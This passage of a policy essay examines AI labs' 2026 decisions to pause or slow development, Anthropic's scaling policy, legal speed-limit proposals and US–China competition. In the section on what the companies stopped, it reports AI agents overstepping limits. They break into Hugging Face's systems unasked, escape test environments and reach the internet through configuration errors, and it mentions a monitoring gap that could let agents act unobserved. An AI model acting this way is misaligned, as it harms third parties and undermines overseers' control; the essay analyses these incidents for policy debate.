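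Without ChatGPT, other companies would probably have released a popular chatbot within a year or two. Meta had released a chatbot in August 2022, and Shazeer and De Freitas had opened theirs, Character.AI, to the public in September. Neither made Google change its policy, which it did only when ChatGPT attracted a million people in five days, a success that OpenAI had not foreseen. The executives who approved ChatGPT's release therefore had far more influence over their competitors than they realised, and they approved it without considering how Google would respond.

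## Anthropic's promise to pause, and what became of it

Anthropic kept its first chatbot private in 2022 to avoid pushing the field forward, but that reason disappeared once OpenAI released ChatGPT. In September 2023 Anthropic promised that if it lacked the safeguards a more powerful model required, it would stop training such models until it had them. This commitment depended less on what competitors did. In February 2026 the company made it depend on how far ahead of its rivals it was.

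### How good practice is supposed to spread

Amodei calls the theory behind Anthropic a "race to the top". A careful company can publish its safety techniques for others to use, and its detailed reports on risk help the public judge the whole industry. Competition for staff and customers then pushes other companies to match it. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

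The mechanism is plausible, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. A safety practice that attracts them may well be cheaper than the raises OpenAI gave its founding team to keep them from DeepMind. But Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, likes this mechanism. However, he points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates for jobs at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so its rivals may get a false impression of what matters to recruits.

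Anthropic has more influence if it is near the front. Amodei says the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully. Big Technology's 2025 profile *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reports that he hoped the company's growth would help him influence the industry's direction. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* reports that Anthropic had about 40 people in April 2022 and a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026. Amodei concedes that a leading company also speeds up the field, so the strategy has a drawback even when it works.

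The theory is weakest for a promise to pause. A company loses little by copying a rival's filter for dangerous requests, and may please its customers. But if it copies a pause, it loses time to every competitor that doesn't, and attracting a few recruits who approve of the pause is unlikely to make up for that.

### A pause with conditions

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model would need when it reached each one. For example, if tests showed that a model could give a beginner real help in making a biological weapon, Anthropic would need better protection against theft of the model and better ways of blocking dangerous requests. If these weren't ready, it would have to wait until they were. The company called its levels AI Safety Levels, after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for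 dangerous microbes. The idea resembles the levels of containment that geneticists agreed on at Asilomar.

Setting thresholds in advance helps because executives choose them before they know which product the rules will delay. The policy affected at least one release. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, although it was not sure the model needed them. But the company wrote the thresholds, judged whether its models had reached them, and could rewrite the policy.

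Anthropic changed its promise to pause in a version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the new version, Anthropic relied more on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

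The reported condition would seldom require Anthropic to pause, unless a lead of a few months counts as significant. In November Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If every company adopted the same condition, at most one would have to pause at any time, and it could resume as soon as the others caught up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with a large lead can be cautious and still win the race, but the danger is greatest when the lead is small, which is when the condition would let Anthropic continue.

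Anthropic explained its view of unilateral restraint more fully that June. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) describes a report in which the company said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. Even if that forecast is correct, stopping alone could still achieve something. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint lowers the risk considerably although its rivals finish almost as soon, mainly because each lab adds its own share of the danger. If the danger depends only on the most capable lab, Anthropic's pessimism is easier to justify.

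OpenAI's safety policy of April 2025, the Preparedness Framework, also lets the company relax its requirements in response to competitors, but only after a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy requires only that a rival be close behind, even if that rival is being just as careful.

OpenAI's clause makes most sense for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, a second company prevents less harm by refusing. The clause makes less sense for loss of control, because a second badly controlled system adds another chance of an accident. Under either policy, the company judges for itself what its rivals have done or how close they are. People easily overestimate a competitor they fear, as OpenAI's founders did in 2016.

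### When AI speeds up the research

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and in 2026 outsiders began to ask whether the company had crossed it. METR examined Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

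METR also estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase came from AI itself, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press article published by WPXI. The estimate is rough, and Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic said the same within weeks, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

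Few outsiders can check these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

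McCandlish's worry is reasonable, but it raises a problem for the race to the top. The theory relies on companies sharing detailed analyses of risk, and competitors can use an analysis of why research is speeding up to speed up their own. Gan's finding that openness slows a race assumes that every lab publishes, and a lab that published alone might just help the others. So Anthropic can defend its secrecy on safety grounds, and the public has to take more of its claims on trust.

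### What Anthropic held back in 2026

Despite the weaker promise, Anthropic did limit the release of a model in 2026. In April it introduced Claude Mythos Preview through a programme named Project Glasswing. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's filing for its share sale says that it initially restricted access to selected organisations for cybersecurity work because of what the model could do. Anthropic therefore gave up sales to everyone else for a time, but it remained free to continue improving its models.

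Anthropic's restraint with Mythos Preview was also much more visible than its decision to hold back Claude in 2022, because customers and competitors could see both the model and the limits on it. Other companies can hardly imitate restraint they don't know about, so the 2022 decision, Anthropic's first important act of restraint, could not have started a race to the top.

The steps that Amodei announced on 30 November went further, because some of them slowed the development of new models:

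- Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. It wanted time to protect the models' weights, the numbers that determine how they work, and to improve their alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Diario TI reports that the company may still use it for safety and alignment research during that time.
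- More than 100 employees are moving to safety projects, in addition to the dozens who had already moved. Most of the earlier group came from the teams that train and run models, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and the new group includes senior technical leaders.
- Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make the weights harder to steal.

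La Nación reports that Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own waiting period is less than a quarter as long. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes it as an experiment and a small first step.

Anthropic also paused some releases, but press reports confuse this with the six-week delay. That delay applies to pretraining, so the delayed model does not yet exist. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, instead describes the six weeks as a delay to the public release of Anthropic's latest model. Johnson also quotes Amodei describing two further delays. Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests, and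 had limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

Amodei, the chief executive, has therefore confirmed the hold on releases, but he did not name the models or say when the pause began. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to its best ones. This doesn't contradict Amodei, because those releases may have come before the pause, but it means nobody outside the company can tell how much the pause delayed.

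A six-week delay would take away most of the lead of a company two months ahead of its nearest rival, which is why Amodei calls the delay "very substantial". It makes much less difference to the pace of research. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, stopping all work on capabilities for six weeks would reduce that to about 1.8 times over a year. Anthropic postponed only pretraining, so the actual slowdown would be smaller.

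The executives could have decided otherwise. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz analyses the company's October filing and finds that a special class of share will let the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely. With the employees' support, they can also overrule the trust set up to oversee the company. Shareholders therefore had little power to prevent the delay, and they don't seem to have minded it. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

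Mowshowitz had concluded from the same filing that Anthropic would not pace itself alone, apart from admitting outside evaluators. Five weeks later, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else. Amodei believed his American rivals were only a few months behind, and nothing suggests he was wrong. He therefore expected the delay to shrink the company's lead, and he went ahead even though the policy rewritten in February might not have required it. The delay is good evidence that a frontier lab can choose to slow down for several weeks, but much weaker evidence that it could do so for a year, during which rivals could take its customers.

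### Which practices spread

If the race to the top works, rivals should have adopted some of Anthropic's practices. The record so far is mixed.

| Anthropic's practice | What happened at its rivals |
|---|---|
| Keeping Claude private, 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google then hurried to release Bard |
| A written policy tying safeguards to dangerous capabilities, September 2023 | OpenAI published one in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024 |
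| A promise to pause if safeguards are lacking, 2023 | OpenAI's 2025 policy allows weaker requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system, and Anthropic later weakened its own promise |
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access, September 2026 | The White House accord, which six companies signed, advocates similar steps |
| Delayed pretraining and a 14-day wait, November 2026 | Too early to tell |

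Written safety policies are the best example of a practice that spread, but the dates alone don't prove that Anthropic was the cause. The British government had asked AI companies to publish such policies before its summit on AI safety in November 2023, and OpenAI may have begun its own policy before it saw Anthropic's. The White House also helped spread the use of outside evaluators. In both cases a government and the market encouraged the same practice, and it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

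The practices that spread were fairly easy for the companies to adopt. A company can publish a policy or admit an evaluator and continue training at full speed. Keeping a product private and pausing development both put a company behind its competitors, and those practices either failed to spread or became weaker. Dafoe's theory predicts this pattern, since competition leaves people free to choose between options that compete about equally well. Five practices are too few to confirm the theory, but they give little reason to expect hiring and publicity to slow the race by themselves. Amodei doesn't expect them to either, and he told readers in November that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public.

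The November delay will be a better test because it is expensive and public. The first signs were mixed. Within hours of Amodei's announcement, Diario TI reports, OpenAI published its own proposal for limiting AI, but it relied on standards that companies would agree among themselves. The day before the announcement, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind had credited a leap in its Gemini model to self-improvement, the process Anthropic's 14-day wait is supposed to slow.

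### Whether the strategy feeds the race

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is running two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and that it draws its rivals into both. He thinks even the industry's best safety practices are woefully inadequate, so he considers this a bad trade. He adds that Anthropic could give up the lead and still set an example, as Amodei admits.

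The release of ChatGPT offers some support for this criticism. If The Atlantic's sources are right, OpenAI hurried partly because it had heard about Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic would then have sped up a rival just by having a good model, even though it was keeping the model private to avoid that. The pace that METR found is also awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. And Mowshowitz reads the October filing as saying that Anthropic's business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

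That warning to investors is compatible with Amodei's request for a legal speed limit, because a company can believe it must go fast while its competitors do and still prefer a rule that slows everyone. But no such rule exists yet, and Anthropic has told investors that its business depends on the speed Amodei wants the law to limit.

Amodei answers that Anthropic has made the total risk smaller than it would be without the company. He says it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, though he concedes that it has made many mistakes. The delays to Claude, Mythos Preview and the next model support his claim about sacrifices, but they don't settle whether the total risk is smaller, because that depends on what would have happened if nobody had founded Anthropic. Its researchers would presumably have worked somewhere else, perhaps at OpenAI or Google, and might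 have sped up those companies instead.

This argument was stronger when the company was small. If its founders had stayed at OpenAI in 2021, OpenAI would have had more good researchers and one fewer competitor, and whether it would have moved faster or slower is hard to say. By 2026 Anthropic was raising tens of billions of dollars and buying enormous amounts of computing power, and some of that money might otherwise never have gone into AI. The case for the strategy now depends on whether Anthropic's influence over its rivals has grown too, and the written policies and outside evaluators are modest evidence that it has.

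In November Amodei also wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This new promise sounds stronger than the policy adopted in February, because it has no exception for a rival close behind. But it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which an outside evaluator cannot test, whereas the 2023 policy tied a pause to tests of what a model could do.

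## The pauses of 2026 and the proposals for a common pace

Anthropic's six-week delay was the latest of several decisions to slow down in 2026, but the idea of a pause was already more than three years old. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading lab stopped. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

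Amodei still thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of the day couldn't act coherently in the world and had little ability to deceive, so he compares research on their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, but the signatories of the 2023 call for a pause also wanted labs and governments to use the time to agree on safety rules and set up oversight. Neither task required better models. In July 2026 employees of the leading companies were still writing that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set a common pace, though work on those tools could have started three years earlier.

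### What the companies stopped

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be taking a security test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but nobody had asked the agents to attack the company. Over the next two months, OpenAI repeatedly paused some of its work.

Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

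| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | An unreleased model escaped its test environment | Reinforcement learning aimed at models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The same concerns | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Followed break-ins by its own models during tests | Riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks |
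| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | The model's public release, planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No incident | Pretraining of its next main model | At least six weeks, until January |

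*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety in August. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) added that OpenAI was slowing releases as well as development. The slowdown was short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, six days later.

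The September pause was broader. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments, and the agents succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, tightened its network and resumed training.

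OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. In the statement quoted by The Tribune, it said agents had no easy way to get online without its monitors noticing, which does not rule out harder ones. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, published a review they had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

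Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably mattered more to customers, since OpenAI had planned to sell it to them. Reuters reported the decision in September, citing The Wall Street Journal. But OpenAI kept releasing powerful systems. By 6 November it had launched GPT-6 Cyber, which has the company's "critical" rating for cybersecurity, according to a headline listed by Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). "Critical" is the highest level of danger in OpenAI's safety policy.

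Anthropic's summer pause is less well known than its November delay. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had stopped using some higher-risk training environments for several weeks and had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outsiders. A training environment is a set of tasks a model practises on, so Anthropic could suspend the ones it thought most likely to teach bad habits without stopping all training.

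### What the competitors did meanwhile

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared August 2026 to a yellow flag in a motor race, when drivers may not overtake. He added that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down, and releases continued. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August and xAI released Grok 4.6 two days later, as Hindustan Times and 9to5Mac reported. Google announced its first Gemini 4 model on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news and commentary, reports four Gemini 4 releases between mid-October and 18 November.

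These releases don't show how fast the other companies were training during OpenAI's pauses, because a model on sale in October may have finished training months earlier. Meta had also delayed some of its own models over safety concerns, but no other company is known to have stopped training because OpenAI did. OpenAI's executives may have paused even though they expected their rivals to continue.

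OpenAI says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it has given no figure. An 11-day pause would use up about an eighth of a three-month lead, which would be a setback but would not decide the race. But a company that paused that long after every serious incident might lose its lead within a year or two.

OpenAI paused each time after something had gone wrong, and it ended the September pause once it thought it had made enough repairs. Pausing for repairs doesn't commit a company to a slower pace of development. OpenAI's decisions are good evidence that a frontier lab can stop for a short time, but little evidence of whether it would slow down for a year while its systems appeared to be working. Anthropic's November delay is closer to pacing, since no incident caused it, but it is also short.

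Tan predicted that small disasters will fail as warnings because competitors still gain by being first. The Hugging Face incident was a small disaster that did serve as a warning to OpenAI, and it helped convince Amodei that the whole industry should slow down. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Most didn't, at least if that means stopping some training, so Tan's prediction may be more accurate for companies that only read about an accident than for the company that has it.

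### The employees' letter and the September plan

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July by employees of frontier companies, has 1,171 signatures. According to the statement, each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This wording leaves open the possibility of resisting the pressure, though people sometimes take it to mean that no company can slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further in a personal comment, writing that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Within weeks, OpenAI had stopped part of its training.

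The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, so that society would have the option later. They did not ask for a slowdown itself, so there is nothing to enforce yet. Limiting the request in this way also made the statement easier to sign for people who disagree about whether to slow down now.

Many of those people have considerable power. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief science officer, who co-founded the company. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, wrote that he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Some of the people in charge therefore want a common pace, but they may doubt that their rivals would keep to it or that the law would let them agree on it.

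That September, Altman told staff at a company meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). It was doubtful that they would all agree.

The plan that Amodei published on 12 September had three steps, each with different people in charge. In the first, which any company could take alone, outside evaluators embedded in the company would check whether it kept its safety commitments. They would report incidents, but the plan gave them no power to stop a training run. In the second, companies and democratic governments would set common standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Altman and Musk responded favourably to the plan.

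The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures might catch a company that ignores its own safety rules, but the accord sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. It is also voluntary, so no court can punish a company for breaking it.

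Siegler describes two other ideas, both based on testing: a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release, and a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body that would test models from across the industry. Either would slow a developer whose model failed the tests. But a model can speed up AI research inside a company long before its release, so tests at release could come too late to control the pace.

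### A waiting period in law

The plan that Amodei published on 30 November would give public officials the power to stop a company. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives a detailed account of his five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training, internal use and release, and would report serious incidents.
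- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
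- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. An agency would set the levels.

Suppose a company has just finished a model that does research twice as fast as its old one, and each later model doubles the speed again. With the old model's help, each new model would take six months to build. If the company uses each model for research as soon as it is finished, the next three take 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, or 5.25 months in total. With a 90-day waiting period, it has to use older models in the meantime, and the next three take 4.5, 3 and 1.5 months, or 9 months in total.

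Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. In the example, the wait slows development considerably, but the models still arrive faster and faster. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, made this objection to the real proposal in an interview quoted by Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He said the proposed waiting periods were too short and nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. An agency could address this by lengthening the wait as research sped up, but it would have to notice the acceleration in time and resist pressure from the companies.

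A fixed wait is easier to apply than most safety rules because nobody has to measure how dangerous a model is. Officials would still need to know when the company finished the model, whether it was much more capable than the last one, and what the company then used it for. Embedded evaluators could find this out, but officials outside the company probably couldn't. The speed limit therefore depends on both the third and fourth principles.

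Amodei also opposes using a federal law to weaken other protections. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company should remain liable for harm caused by its carelessness even if it complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with him about much else, strongly agrees on both points.

### OpenAI's limits and the ban bill

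In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

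OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. If a model always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. A lower score is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has started to publish its own scores.

Perplexity is attractive for a common rule because it gives a number that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model. But the score depends on which text the model has to predict and how the company breaks it into pieces. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. A model might also become much better at using tools without becoming much better at predicting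 text. A limit based mainly on perplexity could miss that change, so the other tests would have to detect it.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI's main reason for wanting shared standards is still a good one. The company says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this ignorance can be enough to keep two firms racing when both would prefer to slow down. Publishing scores might help a little, but a rival would learn more from an inspector who could see what OpenAI was training.

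Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Sanders argues that slowing down is not enough, just as a driver heading for a cliff should brake rather than ease off the accelerator.

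A developer could violate a ban on superintelligence alone by accident, because it might not know that a model surpassed human abilities until after training it. The temporary pause partly avoids this problem by stopping advanced development earlier. But Congress would have to define "advanced", and a future Congress could approve regulations that permitted much of what the sponsors hoped to prevent.

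By early December Congress had passed none of these proposals. Lotz (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that states have led regulation so far and that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift. The next Congress may be more willing to restrict AI, but for now each company chooses its own limits on speed.

### Self-interest and regulatory capture

Many critics doubt the companies' motives. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* points out that Anthropic called for a global slowdown in June, days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares. Sceptics see such warnings as advertisements for the power of a company's products. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. OpenAI had a more immediate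 reason to do less, since Siddiqui reports that it was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 tier.

Slowing down could also save labs money. According to UA.News, Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that each more capable model costs much more than the last. If a lab didn't have to keep spending billions on the race, he argues, investors would more easily see how it could become profitable. Opposing a slowdown can be just as self-interested. Jensen Huang, who disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, heads Nvidia, which sells the chips for the next models.

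A rule can be useful even if the companies that propose it will profit, so Congress can't decide whether to adopt it from their motives alone. But those motives help predict which rules the companies will support. A leading company has reason to support a limit that preserves the current ranking of companies and to oppose one that lets a regulator stop its next training run. Amodei's November principles include both kinds of limit, so his proposal is harder to dismiss as self-interest than a simple freeze would be.

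Anthropic's lobbying is stronger evidence for its critics. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of the proposals in Amodei's essay. But he says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have overridden some state AI laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. As a test, he suggests writing the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic publicly supports it. Until someone writes that bill, Anthropic's November delay is evidence that it will make some sacrifice, but not that it will accept a regulator's authority.

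A related objection is regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but never mentions controlling the officials who could shut it off. He also expects rules written for labs with large legal teams to protect those labs.

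Amodei's plan would exempt smaller companies, which partly addresses this. A start-up with a modest model wouldn't need the lawyers. But the plan leaves regulators to decide where the frontier begins, so a company could face the full set of rules just as it became a serious rival to Anthropic.

The economist Alex Tabarrok, also quoted by UA.News, doubts that this is how capture works. He says it usually happens slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and mostly distrust the industry. Anthropic's draft bill fits both views. The company promoted rules that suited it, but one of its main lobbyists promised to revise the draft after it became public.

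### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, because customers usually end up paying more. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that if a court treated a coordinated pause as such an agreement, the pause would be illegal even if the companies could show that it made people safer. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful.

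Lawfare discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. The developers investigate the danger, reduce it, and resume work once they meet an agreed safety standard. The scheme has several versions, and the legal risk depends on how firmly each one commits the companies to stopping.

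A government could remove most of the difficulty by ordering the pause itself. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination will need government support for this reason. A weaker option needs no new law. Competition law mainly concerns agreements, so each company can normally decide by itself to slow down and publish what it has done, as Anthropic did in November. Its rivals can then do the same.

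### Too little restraint, or too much

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think that Amodei's plan gives regulators a task nobody can do. Scientists don't know how to reliably determine what dangers a model might pose, so a regulator that judged models one at a time could approve a dangerous one. The company would then carry on "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to the second and fifth principles, which depend on tests, but it applies much less to the waiting period. A regulator that knew its tests were poor could also still refuse permission when in doubt.

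People who think a legal speed limit goes too far can argue that full recursive self-improvement may be a long way off. The evidence is incomplete. Noahpinion, a blog on economics, cites an open-ended AI safety research project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 percent in a similar amount of time. It also cautions that such results don't show when AI will do all the research by itself. But a law takes time to pass, and a waiting period would do a company little harm while its models still contributed little to research, because older models would be almost as useful.

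Amodei opposes a complete stop, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first. The same fear could count against his speed limit, since those states might not adopt one. He answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He also estimates that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the example above, the 90-day wait delays the company by 3.75 months over three models, which is more than half of a six-month lead.

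## The race between the United States and China

Comparing a delay of 3.75 months with a lead of six months assumes that Chinese labs would keep their present speed while American labs slowed down. Most people who give China as the reason not to slow down make the same assumption. *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying in November that there was "no turning back" and that American labs were the country's "shield" against foreign AI. This view combines the claims that China is close behind, that it is trying to build the same thing, and that it would overtake the United States if American labs slowed down. The first claim could be true even if the other two were false.

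### How close China is

In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese politics and technology, reviewed the main estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI models. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates models by their public release and finds that Chinese ones have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. This probably understates the gap, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, whereas Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's analyst would add about two months to account for this difference.

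IFP, an American think tank, bases its estimate on computing power instead. The top American labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad, and past trends suggest that this should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates that Chinese labs make up about 6.5 months through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. That leaves a gap of about 6.5 months, close to Epoch's figure. The agreement gives both estimates some support, but it may be partly luck, because there is little evidence about how much distillation helps.

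The gap also changes from month to month. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared in July, Aqib Zakaria said in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that everyone in the American AI community was now "a little bit afraid", after months in which the United States had been pulling further ahead. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports a forecast by Jie Tang, co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, that China would match Claude Mythos before the end of 2026, which would be within nine months of Anthropic introducing Mythos Preview. While trying to get export restrictions lifted, Jensen Huang claimed that China was "nanoseconds behind", which is much harder to reconcile with the estimates.

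So the first claim is true if "close" means less than a year.

### Whether China is trying to build the same thing

American politicians often describe AI as a race with a single winner. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Trump has since written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

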